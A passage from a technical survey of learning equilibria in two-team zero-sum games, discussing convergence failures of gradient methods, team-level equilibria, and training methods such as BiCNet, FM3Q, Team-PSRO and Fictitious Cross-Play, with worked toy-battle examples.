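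The main assumption is that, for every pair of stationary policies, the expected time to reach any state from any other is at most some finite $L$, which the players need not know. A battle that ends violates this because the game never leaves the final state. Starting a new battle after each one can solve that problem, though this changes the game a little because the rewards of later battles then count too. The toy battle with restarts satisfies the assumption with $L = 2$, because each step ends the battle with probability at least 1/2 whatever the teams do.

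Most battles would still fail the test, because it covers every pair of policies, including foolish ones. In the earlier example of a vehicle that can fire from afar or advance first, a policy of always firing from afar never reaches the nearby position, so no finite $L$ exists. The number of actions is also an obstacle for teams, because the number of steps needed for a given gap grows as the fourth power of $A + B$. For two commanders with ten agents each and eight actions per agent, that fourth power is about $2 \times 10^{37}$.

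Zhang also proves the fourth kind of guarantee. If the opponent's policy converges, by any method, the learner's result approaches that of a best response. Against the Red commander who shields target 1 with probability 0.6, a Blue commander using this method would eventually get the 0.488 available from a best response, unlike one using minimax Q-learning.

### Two against two: team matching pennies

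Optimistic and extragradient methods can fail to converge when each side is no longer a single agent but a team, as Kalogiannis and colleagues prove with a small game in their 2023 paper on two-team games. Each team has two agents, and every agent chooses heads or tails. If both teams' agents match their teammates, the teams play matching pennies for a stake of 1. If only one team's agents match, that team wins a smaller amount $\omega$, between 0 and 1. If neither team's agents match, neither team wins anything. Team A's payoffs are as follows.

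| | B: both heads | B: split | B: both tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: both heads | $1$ | $\omega$ | $-1$ |
| A: split | $-\omega$ | $0$ | $-\omega$ |
| A: both tails | $-1$ | $\omega$ | $1$ |

With $\omega = 1$ this is Schulman and Vazirani's unison game for teams of two, which has equilibria without randomisation. If the agents within each team agree and A loses 1, an A agent who switched would split the team, which would still lose 1, so the agent has no reason to switch. When $\omega$ is below 1, splitting the team reduces the loss, so these equilibria disappear.

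Write the four probabilities of heads as $1/2 + a_1$ and $1/2 + a_2$ for team A, and $1/2 + b_1$ and $1/2 + b_2$ for team B. Team A's expected payoff simplifies to

$$(a_1+a_2)(b_1+b_2) + 2\omega\,(a_1a_2 - b_1b_2).$$

The first term is ordinary matching pennies between the teams. The second rewards each team for leaning the same way as a unit. In an equilibrium where everyone randomises, no agent's payoff can depend on its own probability, so

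$$b_1+b_2+2\omega a_2 = 0, \qquad b_1+b_2+2\omega a_1 = 0,$$

and similarly $a_1+a_2 = 2\omega b_1 = 2\omega b_2$. Teammates must therefore have equal probabilities, with $b = -\omega a$ and $a = \omega b$. Together these give $a = -\omega^2 a$, so $a$ and $b$ are both zero. Kalogiannis and colleagues also rule out the cases in which some agents do not randomise. The only agent-level equilibrium is for all four agents to choose heads half the time.

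Now let the agents learn by gradient descent-ascent. The two teammates on team A change their probabilities in proportion to

$$b_1+b_2+2\omega a_2 \quad\text{and}\quad b_1+b_2+2\omega a_1.$$

Any difference $a_1 - a_2$ between teammates shrinks at rate $2\omega$, because each moves towards what the other is doing. But their shared lean $a_1+a_2$ grows at the same rate. Once one agent slightly favours heads, its teammate gains by favouring heads too, which gives the first agent a reason to favour heads more. Team B responds to the lean, team A responds to team B, and their strategies spiral outwards.

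This happens because the equilibrium rules out gains only from deviations by single agents. If team B stayed at 1/2, team A's agents would earn $\omega/2$ by both showing heads every time. Neither would gain by doing so alone, but small steps by both lead to this joint deviation.

The table compares matching pennies with the team game at $\omega = 1/2$. The step size is 0.025 for matching pennies and 0.05 for the team game, so that play circles the equilibrium at roughly the same speed in both. Each figure is the change per step in the distance from equilibrium, which for the team game is measured in the teams' shared leans.

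| Method | Matching pennies | Team matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | +0.5% | +5.5% |
| Optimistic gradient descent-ascent | −0.5% | +4.8% |
| Extragradient | −0.5% | +4.8% |

In matching pennies, the players move outwards only because they take finite steps along a circle, and looking ahead corrects the overshoot. In the team game, the outward push would remain however small the steps were, and looking ahead barely reduces it.

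Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that, for every $\omega$ between 0 and 1, all three methods have zero probability of converging from a random starting point if the step sizes are below certain limits. The same is true of optimistic multiplicative weights, which multiplies each action's probability by a factor that depends on its recent payoffs.

Averaging the agents' policies does not generally make these methods reach a Nash equilibrium. In simulations of a variant of the game with less symmetric payoffs, the average policies converged, but to points that were not Nash equilibria. Some of the methods did succeed in another two-team problem, in which two agents generate data meant to look like draws from a mixture of two bell curves and two opposing agents try to distinguish the generated data from real draws. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent and extragradient converged in this problem,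 while plain gradient descent-ascent did not.

### Why the trace is zero

There is a general reason to expect this instability. Close to an equilibrium, gradient descent-ascent behaves like a linear system. The table gives the matrix of this system, $H$, for team matching pennies. Each row shows how one agent's gradient responds to the four agents' probabilities.

| Gradient for | Effect of $a_1$ | Effect of $a_2$ | Effect of $b_1$ | Effect of $b_2$ |
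|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, agent 1 | $0$ | $2\omega$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| Team A, agent 2 | $2\omega$ | $0$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| Team B, agent 1 | $-1$ | $-1$ | $0$ | $2\omega$ |
| Team B, agent 2 | $-1$ | $-1$ | $2\omega$ | $0$ |

The diagonal is zero because an agent's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so changing them does not change its own gradient. This is true of any finite game. The sum of the diagonal, called the trace, equals the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how disturbances behave in different directions. Disturbances grow if the eigenvalue's real part is positive and shrink if it is negative, and a nonzero imaginary part means they rotate. Since the diagonal is zero, the eigenvalues add to zero, so if disturbances shrink in one direction, they must grow in another.

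Here the eigenvalue $-2\omega$ occurs twice and corresponds to differences between teammates, while the pair $2\omega \pm 2i$ corresponds to the leans that teammates share. In ordinary matching pennies the eigenvalues are $\pm 4i$, which means pure rotation.

Kalogiannis and colleagues use the zero trace to prove a broader theorem about plain gradient descent-ascent. With small steps, the method almost never converges to an equilibrium in which every agent uses all its actions, unless that equilibrium is "weakly stable". In a weakly stable equilibrium, forcing one agent to stick to a single action leaves its teammates indifferent among theirs. Mixed equilibria almost never have this property if the payoffs contain no exact ties. There is no such general theorem for the other three methods, and Kalogiannis and colleagues calculate the eigenvalues for team matching pennies directly.

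The proof of the broader theorem has a gap in a borderline case. A zero trace leaves open the possibility that every eigenvalue is zero. To exclude it, the proof uses an inequality of Ky Fan to infer that some eigenvalue has a negative real part, but that inequality only limits how large the real parts can be. In a game where team A's payoff is

$$a_1a_2 - b_1b_2 + a_1b_1 - a_2b_2,$$

the equilibrium at zero is not weakly stable, and yet all four eigenvalues are zero. Gradient descent-ascent still leaves this equilibrium, moving the same distance at every step, so the theorem may well be true. The gap does not affect team matching pennies, where the eigenvalues are known.

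### Holding the agents near a moving reference point

Kalogiannis and colleagues borrow a remedy from control engineering. Each agent keeps a second, slowly changing copy of its policy as a reference point. Let $z$ be the list of all agents' probabilities, $\theta$ the list of reference points, and $g(z)$ the usual gradient step. The updates are

$$z' = z + \eta\, g(z) + \eta k\,(z-\theta), \qquad \theta' = \theta + \eta p\,(z-\theta),$$

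followed by a correction if a probability leaves the range from 0 to 1. With a negative $k$, the extra term pulls each agent back towards its reference point, and the reference point slowly follows the agent. The method can come to rest only if $z = \theta$, where the extra term vanishes, so it adds no new resting points. Each agent can run it without knowing anyone else's reference point.

The pull has to be strong enough to overcome the outward push. If it is too strong, the agent hardly moves relative to its reference point, and the two drift outwards together. For team matching pennies, this gives the range

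$$-2\omega - \frac{2}{\omega} \;<\; k \;<\; -2\omega,$$

or $-5 < k < -1$ when $\omega = 1/2$. Kalogiannis and colleagues used $k = -1.1$ and $p = 0.3$, and all four agents converged to 1/2.

For other games, the theorem requires $H$ to have no zero eigenvalue. It also requires that, among the eigenvalues $\rho$ with a positive real part, the smallest value of $|\rho|^2/\mathrm{Re}(\rho)$ exceed the largest real part. The second condition fails if any of these eigenvalues is real, so every growing disturbance must also rotate. If both conditions hold, the agents converge for a suitable $k$ with small enough $p$ and $\eta$.

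This is one of the few guarantees for the current policies of two full teams, but it covers only games with a single state and starting points close enough to the equilibrium. A designer also cannot check the conditions without knowing the eigenvalues at the equilibrium the agents are still trying to find. A second theorem drops the condition on rotation by allowing $k$ and $p$ to be matrices, but choosing them may require knowledge of the equilibrium, and the agents' updates may then depend on one another. Some such limits are to be expected, since finding an equilibrium between two teams is PPAD-complete.

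### A team against one adversary

Gradient methods can go wrong even if the enemy is a single agent. Take one step of the toy battle, and let Blue's agents fire at target 1 with probabilities $1/2 + a_1$ and $1/2 + a_2$ while Red shields it with probability $1/2 + c$. Blue wins with probability

$$\tfrac14 + a_1a_2 - c\,(a_1+a_2).$$

The eigenvalues at the team-maxmin equilibrium are $-1$ and $(1 \pm i\sqrt7)/2$. They again add to zero, and the complex pair has a positive real part. If all three agents take small gradient steps from almost any point near this equilibrium, they spiral outwards until both Blue agents always fire at the same target. Red then learns to shield that target every time. No agent can now gain by changing its own policy, so learning stops. The current policies have converged to an agent-level equilibrium, but it is the one worth $-0.909$ to Blue instead of the one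 worth $-0.189$.

The outcome changes if Red moves faster than Blue. Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, prove that the following method, IPGmax, finds an approximate agent-level equilibrium in any discounted stochastic game between a team and one adversary:

1. The adversary computes a best response to the team's current policies.
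2. Each teammate takes one gradient step against that response, without coordinating with the others.
3. After many rounds, the method selects the team's policies from one of them. The guarantee is for the best round, but trying a few rounds at random finds a good one with high probability.
4. A linear program finds the adversary's equilibrium policy.

The last step is necessary because a best response need not belong to an equilibrium. When Blue's agents each pick a target with probability 1/2, always shielding target 1 is a best response for Red, but Blue would then switch to target 2. The linear program finds the strategy in which Red shields each target with equal probability, so neither Blue agent gains by changing its strategy.

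In the toy battle, IPGmax brings Blue close to the better equilibrium. Whenever the agents favor target 1, Red immediately shields it, and the gradients push both agents back. This fails only if both agents start out always firing at the same target, because the gradients are then zero. In general, the theorem guarantees only some agent-level equilibrium, which may be bad for the team.

The running time is polynomial in the number of states, the total number of actions, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the most that any agent could still gain. The total number of actions is the sum over all agents, so ten teammates with eight actions each count as 80 instead of $8^{10}$. The theorem is valuable because it shows that the running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the team. However, the paper's formula for the number of rounds gives enormous values,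 such as more than $10^{21}$ for a game with one state, six actions in total, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In practice, far fewer rounds may be enough.

IPGmax computes an equilibrium but does not learn one from experience, because its linear program needs the rewards and transition probabilities that the adversary faces. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) removed this requirement. In its method, the adversary maximises its reward minus a small penalty proportional to the sum of its squared discounted visit counts over all state-action pairs. The penalty makes the adversary's best policy unique and favours spreading its choices, so no linear program is necessary. For example, when Blue's agents pick each target half the time, Red's best policy under the penalty is to shield each target half the time.

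All agents then learn from the states they see and their own rewards. The number of samples they need is polynomial in the same quantities as before and in two measures of how well the starting states cover the game. Every state must have some chance of being the starting state, which is easier to arrange in a simulator than Zhang's condition on travel times. The result holds on average over runs, and again only for the best round. The two sides must also take turns, and the adversary runs a whole learning process between the team's steps.

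Neither method covers two full teams. If Red has several agents who choose separately, IPGmax's linear program fails for the same reason as the linear program in Anagnostides and colleagues' 2023 proof. If a commander chooses for all of Red's agents, both theorems apply, but each combination of the agents' actions counts as a separate action.

### Learning between two full teams

A learner has no regret if, in the long run, it does at least as well on average as it would have by always playing the best single action. When all agents in a game with one state learn this way, their average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, whatever the number of agents and their rewards. These equilibria are probability distributions over everyone's actions from which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one action. In one-against-one zero-sum games, the players' separate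 averages then form a Nash equilibrium. This can fail with teams, which is how the averages in the variant of team matching pennies could settle at the wrong point. A coarse correlated equilibrium can even consist entirely of actions that are always worse than some alternative.

Yorulmaz and colleagues give a method for stochastic games with any rewards that reaches approximate coarse correlated equilibria without communication or shared randomness. In a game of $H$ steps, the error after $T$ games is of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$, provided that every agent learns the exact Q-values of its own actions after each game. Halving this bound takes about 1,300 times as many games when $H = 10$, and about 1.3 million times as many when $H = 20$. Discounting helps because the agents can ignore the distant future. They also show, under a standard assumption about PPAD, that independent learners cannot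 always reach such equilibria in polynomial time. Because that proof allows arbitrary rewards, it does not show that two-team games are equally hard.

Team fictitious play has a more ambitious goal, a team-level equilibrium. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2024), in *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games*, designed it for teams that repeatedly play the same one-step game. Every agent records how often the enemy team has used each joint action. In each round, one agent per team reconsiders its action and the others repeat their last one. The chosen agent assumes that its teammates will repeat their last actions and that the enemy will follow its historical frequencies. It picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{u/\tau}$, where $u$ is the action's expected payoff and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how often the agent makes an inferior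 choice.

These inferior choices allow a team to leave a bad plan that no agent gains by abandoning alone. Suppose Blue's agents both fire at target 1, which Red has shielded in 60% of all rounds. This plan wins with probability 0.4, while firing together at target 2 would win with probability 0.6. An agent who switches alone gets 0, but with $\tau = 0.1$ it still switches in 1.8% of its turns. If its teammate has the next turn, the teammate almost always follows. While Red's record stays at 60%, Blue's agents fire together at target 2 in 88% of rounds and at target 1 in 12%.

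Donmez and colleagues prove that the average joint play comes close to a team-level equilibrium. The amounts each team could gain by changing its members' actions together eventually add up to at most $\tau \log |A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of combinations of everyone's actions. In the toy battle, this bound is 0.21 for $\tau = 0.1$ and 0.02 for $\tau = 0.01$. But at the lower temperature, the chance of the first switch in the example falls from 1.8% to about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, so play could take impractically long to reach the tighter bound. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. For two teams of ten with eight actions each, the bound at $\tau = 0.1$ is 4.2, which is useless if payoffs lie between $-1$ and 1.

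The theorem covers two full teams, and more than two if the teams interact in pairs. Teammates may have different rewards, as long as some common team payoff changes by the same amount as an agent's own reward whenever that agent switches actions. Every agent must see its teammates' last actions and the enemy's joint actions. The theorem does not contradict the PPAD-completeness result, because the average joint play can be correlated, and correlated equilibria are easier to compute.

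The correlation also limits how a team can use the result. Teammates need a shared secret signal to reproduce the average after training. They are also predictable during training because most agents repeat their last action, so a Red commander who shielded Blue's previous target would stop nearly every attack.

In simulations with two teams of four agents and $\tau = 0.1$, the possible gain from joint deviations fell close to zero over a million rounds. It did not when the agents used multiplicative weights or a version of fictitious play without the team element. Agents learned faster when teammates chose jointly, in pairs or all together. Donmez and colleagues also extended the method to stochastic games, but they support this extension only with simulations and have no proof. In a small test with two teams of two agents, two states and ten steps per game, this gain again fell close to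 zero.

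## Training methods for opposing teams and their results

Researchers have trained teams for battles far larger than the theorems on learning can cover. How close such a team comes to an equilibrium depends largely on whether it trains against a fixed enemy, a copy of itself, or a growing collection of policies.

### A fixed enemy: BiCNet

Peng and colleagues fixed the enemy's policy in StarCraft combat, which reduced the game to an MDP but risked training BiCNet to beat only that enemy. In the toy battle, a Blue policy trained against a Red that always shields target 1 has a value of 1 against that Red, but about $-0.909$ if Red shields target 2 instead.

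BiCNet arranges the agents in a line. Each agent's part of the network receives a shared observation and a local view, and exchanges numbers with its neighbours in both directions before anyone acts, so every action can depend on what all teammates see. A critic with the same structure estimates a Q-value for each agent. Training moves the shared parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta\, a_j(s)\cdot \nabla_{a_j} Q_i(s,a)\Big].$$

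The second factor measures how agent $i$'s Q-value changes with agent $j$'s action. Each agent therefore learns from its effect on all its teammates as well as on itself.

All agents use the same parameters, so the network does not grow with the team, and a network trained on about three agents can control a larger group. The fixed order of the line gives otherwise identical agents different roles and helps them choose between equally good joint actions. In the toy battle, the first agent could pick a target and pass its choice to the second. BiCNet's agents are therefore closer to a team with a commander than to agents that choose separately, but they need their communication link throughout the battle.

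The opponent in every StarCraft test was the game's built-in AI, a hand-written program. Peng and colleagues trained BiCNet for over 100,000 steps per battle, then tested it in 100 games. They also had the built-in AI play BiCNet's side to measure how hard each battle was.

| Battle | Built-in AI on BiCNet's side | Best other method | BiCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Marines against 30 Zerglings | 1.00 | 1.00 (CommNet) | 1.00 |
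| 5 Marines against 5 Marines | 0.72 | 0.95 (CommNet) | 0.92 |
| 15 Marines against 16 Marines | 0.61 | 0.68 (CommNet) | 0.71 |
| 10 Marines against 13 Zerglings | 0.55 | 0.57 (GMEZO) | 0.64 |
| 15 Wraiths against 17 Wraiths | 0.44 | 0.47 (CommNet) | 0.53 |

CommNet is an earlier network in which agents share an average of their messages. In GMEZO, each agent's action depends explicitly on other agents' actions.

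BiCNet's perfect record in the first battle means little, since the built-in AI also won every game from that side. In the five-against-five battle the teams are equal in number, but the side that attacks first has an advantage. BiCNet's largest gain over the built-in AI, 20 percentage points, came in that battle. Its leads over the best other method are much less certain. They never exceed 7 points, and with each win rate measured over 100 games, the difference between two rates near one half has a standard error of about 7 points.

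Marines controlled independently, without communication, won only 31% of the five-against-five games, where success depends mainly on concentrating fire on one enemy at a time. BiCNet learned this tactic after about ten battles, while CommNet needed more than 50.

Some of BiCNet's other tactics depend on how the enemy behaves. In one battle, four long-range Dragoons face an Ultralisk, a huge creature that fights at close range. One Dragoon attacks while the others retreat. When the Ultralisk turns on the attacker, the Dragoons swap roles. This works because the built-in AI keeps changing targets. An enemy that had learned to finish off one Dragoon first might defeat the tactic, but Peng and colleagues did not test BiCNet against an enemy that learns. The win rates therefore don't measure how close BiCNet is to an equilibrium.

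### Centralised training with decentralised execution

BiCNet's agents share information in both training and battle. Many later methods share it only in training, an approach called centralised training with decentralised execution. The training program can use all the simulator's data, including every agent's observations, but in battle each agent acts only on what it observes itself.

Actor-critic methods give the extra information to the critic, which is needed only during training. Suppose an agent fires at an enemy that teammates outside its view are about to destroy. A critic with only that agent's view would underestimate the team's chances, so training would credit the shot with the victory, whereas a critic with the full view would already predict the victory and the shot would get little credit. In *Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games*, McAleer, Farina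 and colleagues use this approach through MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO in which one critic serves the whole team and teammates share policy parameters.

Agents that train together still need a secret seed to guarantee more than $-0.189$ in the toy battle, because training does not give them a shared random draw in battle.

### Self-play between teams

In self-play, the enemy is a copy of the learning team and improves along with it. OpenAI Five, whose opponents included its own past versions, beat the world champions at Dota 2. But the theory behind self-play applies to games between two players. If each agent treats its teammates as part of the environment, a team can get stuck in an equilibrium where no agent can improve the result by changing its policy alone, even though several agents could do so by changing theirs together.

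Xu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Fictitious Cross-Play*, prove this with a one-step game between two teams of $N$ agents, in which every agent picks 0 or 1:

- If one team picks all 0s and the other all 1s, the team with the 0s wins $C$.
- If one team picks all 0s and the other a mixture, the team with the 0s wins $\varepsilon$ for every 1 in the mixture.
- If neither team picks all 0s, each team's payoff is its own number of 1s minus the other team's.

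Two teams of all 0s draw. The number $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $C$, which is much smaller than $N$.

A team that picks all 0s can never lose, and the only team-level equilibrium is for both teams to pick all 0s. If both teams pick all 1s, an agent that switches to 0 alone loses a point for its team. Both teams picking all 1s is therefore an agent-level equilibrium, even though either team could win $C$ if all its agents switched to 0 together.

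Let $N = 10$, $C = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and let every agent start by picking 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent then gains about 0.99 more on average by picking 1 than by picking 0. Picking 0 helps mainly when the agent's nine teammates all pick 0 too, which happens once in 512 games. This becomes rarer as the others learn to pick 1, so self-play ends with everyone picking 1.

Xu and colleagues' theorem covers any learning rule under which an action that has always looked at least as good as another never loses ground to it. This includes fictitious self-play, multiplicative weights and several other methods that work for two players. They all miss the team-level equilibrium if, for every agent, the initial chance that its teammates all pick 0 is at most

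$$\frac{1}{N+1+2C+\varepsilon}.$$

In the example, this limit is 7.7% and the actual chance is 0.2%. With random starting policies, the probability of escaping the condition shrinks exponentially as the team grows.

They also prove that the same learners reach all 0s from more starting points if the enemy is fixed, and conclude that training against fixed opponents has a much better chance of success, though the theorem does not quantify the improvement. Against a fixed team of all 1s, the ten agents in the example still gain about 0.98 each by picking 1, so they again get stuck at all 1s. A fixed enemy makes the learning problem stationary, but teammates still have to find a joint change that none of them benefits from making alone.

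Combat has similar traps. In Xu and colleagues' seek-attack-defend game, agents collect rewards, and two attackers can take everything the other team has collected unless one of that team's agents defends. A lone attacker achieves nothing and gives up the reward it could have collected, so it is an agent-level equilibrium for every agent to collect, and all the self-play methods they tested got stuck there.

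The same thing happened in MAgent Battle, a fight between two teams of three on a grid. Agents trained by self-play stayed at the edge of the map and struck towards the enemy but never advanced. An agent that advanced alone would have faced three enemies, although the whole team could have won by advancing together.

### Minimax for separate agents: FM3Q

FM3Q, the method of Hu and colleagues, trains both teams at once and aims directly at a minimax solution. Each Blue agent has its own function $Q_i^+$, which scores its actions given what it has seen and done, and each Red agent has a function $Q_j^-$. A mixing network combines these scores into one joint value $Q_{\text{tot}}$ for Blue, subject to

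$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i^+} \ge 0, \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_j^-} \le 0.$$

The network enforces this by reversing the sign of Red's scores and using only non-negative weights. The weights depend on the state, so an agent can count for more in some situations than in others.

Each agent can then simply take the action with its own highest score, without a search through the team's joint actions.

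The condition has a strong consequence. Raising a Blue agent's score never lowers $Q_{\text{tot}}$, so the joint action $a^*$ in which every Blue agent maximises its own score is best for Blue whatever Red does. The same is true of Red's joint action $b^*$. Hence

$$\max_a \min_b Q_{\text{tot}}(a,b) = Q_{\text{tot}}(a^*,b^*) = \min_b \max_a Q_{\text{tot}}(a,b).$$

The pair $(a^*, b^*)$ is a deterministic saddle point, so neither team has any reason to randomise. The toy battle has no such point. Blue should fire at target 2 if Red shields target 1, and at target 1 if Red shields target 2, so no joint action is best in both cases. No mixing network that meets the condition can reproduce this table, and any deterministic policy FM3Q gives Blue can guarantee only $-0.909$. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that FM3Q may not find the equilibrium when a game requires randomisation.

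FM3Q's convergence proof has the same limitation. Like Shapley's, it shows that each update shrinks errors by a factor of $\gamma$. To show that an update can fit its targets exactly, the proof uses the table of targets as the new $Q_{\text{tot}}$ and gives each agent a score of 1 for its part of the minimax joint action and 0 for every other action. This construction works only if the table has a deterministic saddle point. It also lets $Q_{\text{tot}}$ differ between two joint actions even when every agent's score is the same for both, which a mixing network cannot do. The theorem therefore applies to an idealised version of FM3Q, not the network used in the experiments.

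Hu and colleagues tested FM3Q in three small games. In a version of Pong, two agents jointly move each paddle. In a particle game, two teams of three compete to get closer to a target. In RoboMaster, two robots on each side choose where to go and which enemy to shoot. The table gives approximate scores against scripted opponents, over eight training runs per method.

| Game | FM3Q | Best other method |
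|---|---|---|
| Pong, 2 against 2 | 0.95 | 0.8 (PSRO) |
| Particle game, 3 against 3 | 30 | 20 (NXDO) |
| RoboMaster, 2 against 2 | 0.7 | 0.55 (NXDO) |

FM3Q also needed less experience, reaching a score of 0.5 in RoboMaster within 10,000 episodes, while the other methods needed at least 40,000. Hu and colleagues trained new agents to beat each method's stored policies and found that FM3Q's were the least exploitable.

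These games may suit deterministic policies. FM3Q's later policies nearly always beat its earlier ones, whereas in a guessing game like the toy battle, every deterministic policy loses to some other one. The training method may partly explain this improvement, because FM3Q learns from all its past experience, and later policies lost to earlier ones more often when Hu and colleagues limited how much experience it kept.

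### Populations of policies

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) can handle battles without a saddle point, because each team ends up with a mixture of policies. Each team starts with one policy, often a random one, and the method repeats four steps:

1. Play every Blue policy against every Red policy and record the average results in a matrix.
2. Solve this small matrix game, which gives each team a probability for each of its policies.
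3. Train a new Blue policy against Red's mixture and a new Red policy against Blue's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the populations, and stop when neither improves on its team's current result.

In the toy battle with a commander on each side, Blue starts with "always fire at 1" and Red with "always shield 1", a pairing worth $-0.909$ to Blue. Blue adds its best response, "always fire at 2", and Red then adds "always shield 2". Each team now chooses between its two policies with equal probability.

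That is worth only 0.045 to Blue instead of 0.323, even though it looks like the equilibrium. PSRO draws a policy once per battle, so if Blue's first attack meets the shield, Blue keeps firing at the shielded target until it loses. Blue's value is therefore $(1 - 0.909)/2 \approx 0.045$. PSRO has to continue, and could next add a Blue policy that switches targets after a failure, which earns 0.475 against Red's current mixture. NXDO, one of the methods in Hu and colleagues' comparison, lets a team mix its policies afresh at every decision, so the two policies on each side are enough to reach 0.323.

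McAleer and colleagues extend PSRO to teams by training a joint policy for the whole team in the third step. If these best responses are exact and the game is finite, the method eventually stops at a correlated team-maxmin equilibrium. To play it, teammates need a shared random draw that their opponents can't see to choose a joint policy. The guarantee also requires the two teams' rewards to be opposite, so it would not cover the individual rewards in Selmonaj and colleagues' simulated dogfights.

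The theorem does not specify how long this takes. In some games the method must add every deterministic joint policy before it stops, and finding a team's exact best response is intractable in general. In a small poker game, McAleer and colleagues found that progress levelled off even with exact best responses.

For large games, Team-PSRO uses MAPPO to train approximate best responses. A second version, Mix-and-Match, also combines agents from different joint policies. With two agents per team, ten joint policies give 100 combinations without further training, though the program must still play them against the enemy's to fill in the payoff matrix. The extra combinations would not help in the toy battle, where pairing an agent that fires at target 1 with one that fires at target 2 only splits the team's fire.

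McAleer and colleagues compared Team-PSRO and its Mix-and-Match version with only one other method, self-play, in Google Research Football. In this simulated football game, each player could see only the three nearest opponents. All three methods used MAPPO, so they differed mainly in the opponents they trained against. Team-PSRO did better than self-play on all three measures, including goal difference against the built-in AI, and Mix-and-Match did better still.

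### When teammates share one policy

MAPPO's shared parameters can keep Team-PSRO from finding a best response. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a team version of rock-paper-scissors, in which each team has two agents who each choose $a$ or $b$. The team plays rock if both choose $a$, paper if the first chooses $a$ and the second $b$, and scissors if the first chooses $b$.

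Suppose both agents choose $a$ with the same probability $x$. The team then plays paper with probability $x(1-x)$ and scissors with probability $1-x$. Against an enemy that always plays rock, its expected payoff is

$$x(1-x) - (1-x) = -(1-x)^2,$$

which is highest at $x = 1$. The best response with a shared policy is therefore to play rock as well. Team-PSRO starts with rock on both sides, finds nothing better and stops, although either team could win every game with paper. Mixing shared policies does not solve the problem, because none of them plays paper more than a quarter of the time, and the equilibrium requires a third.

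The proof that sharing a network restricts a team assumes that the agents receive identical inputs, as they do in this game. In most battles their inputs differ, so a shared network can give different commands to agents in different positions. It can do so even in rock-paper-scissors if each agent's input includes its number. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much sharing restricts a team in a realistic battle.

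Liu and colleagues' alternative, H-PSRO, gives each agent its own policy and updates the agents one after another. It relies on a formula for the advantage of a joint action, meaning how much better it is than the team's current policy:

$$A(a_1,\dots,a_n) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A_m(a_m \mid a_1,\dots,a_{m-1}).$$

Each term is the gain from agent $m$'s action, given the actions that earlier agents have chosen. If each agent in turn finds an action with a positive term, the joint action must be an improvement. The search grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

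A sequential search that improves steadily can still stop short of a best response. In the toy battle, if both Blue agents always fire at target 1 and Red always shields it, neither agent gains by switching alone, so the search stops at $-0.909$. If the second agent still fired at target 2 some of the time, the first would gain by switching, and the second would then follow. H-PSRO therefore needs enough exploration during training. Liu and colleagues prove that it is never more exploitable than Team-PSRO, but the proof assumes that the sequential search finds the best of all the team's policies.

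Experiments with Team-PSRO and H-PSRO measured exploitability, the total that both teams could gain by changing their joint policies. In a one-step game with different actions for each teammate, it was about 2.95 for Team-PSRO and less than $10^{-6}$ for H-PSRO. In Competitive StarCraft, a version of a standard StarCraft benchmark in which both sides can learn, the reported exploitability on three maps was close to zero for H-PSRO and much higher for Team-PSRO.

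The companion website for *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* gives win rates against teams trained by three cooperative learning methods, in three sets of matches.

| Opponent | H-PSRO's win rates (%) | Team-PSRO's win rates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAT | 34, 89, 59 | 7, 18, 20 |
| HAPPO | 56, 72, 85 | 7, 1, 10 |
| MAPPO | 98, 99, 100 | 100, 100, 95 |

A test against MAPPO alone would have shown almost no difference between the two methods, but they differed greatly against the other opponents. The 34% win rate is hard to reconcile with near-zero exploitability, because an equilibrium policy in a symmetric battle should win at least as often as it loses on average. About a third of the games would have to be draws.

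Estimates of exploitability in large battles are only as good as the challenger that tries to beat the policy. In MAgent Battle, Liu and colleagues compared a closely related method, S-PSRO, with Team-PSRO and with ordinary PSRO, which used one policy for the whole team's joint action. The table gives the estimate from the most successful of five kinds of challenger.

| Battle | Joint actions per team | S-PSRO | Team-PSRO | PSRO |
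|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | $9.3\times10^{3}$ | 9.5 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| 6 against 6 | $8.6\times10^{7}$ | 20.2 | 23.9 | 13.4 |
| 12 against 12 | $7.4\times10^{15}$ | 13.0 | 28.2 | 16.2 |
| 16 against 16 | $1.4\times10^{21}$ | 13.4 | 25.4 | 26.9 |

A policy that chooses joint actions is the least exploitable in small battles and the most exploitable at 16 against 16, as expected, because the number of joint actions grows with team size. But some of the weaker challengers produced negative estimates of exploitability, down to $-10.2$. True exploitability cannot be negative, because a best response does at least as well as the policy it replaces. Those challengers therefore failed to find a reply even as good as that policy, and the best challenger may also have missed a weakness.

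### Combining self-play with a population

PSRO takes a lot of computation because it usually trains each new policy from scratch. Starting from the previous policy would save time, but Xu and colleagues found that this made PSRO get stuck in the same bad equilibrium as self-play. Their method, Fictitious Cross-Play, trains a main policy continuously and trains a series of counter-policies to beat the main policy's past versions. Each counter-policy starts from scratch or from an early version.

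The main policy plays 20% of its games against itself. It plays the rest against its own past versions and the counter-policies, most often against those that beat it most. A counter-policy faces each opponent with a probability proportional to its chance of beating that opponent multiplied by its chance of losing to it. An even match has a weight of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and a match with a 90% favourite has a weight of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, so a new counter-policy mostly faces opponents of about its own strength.

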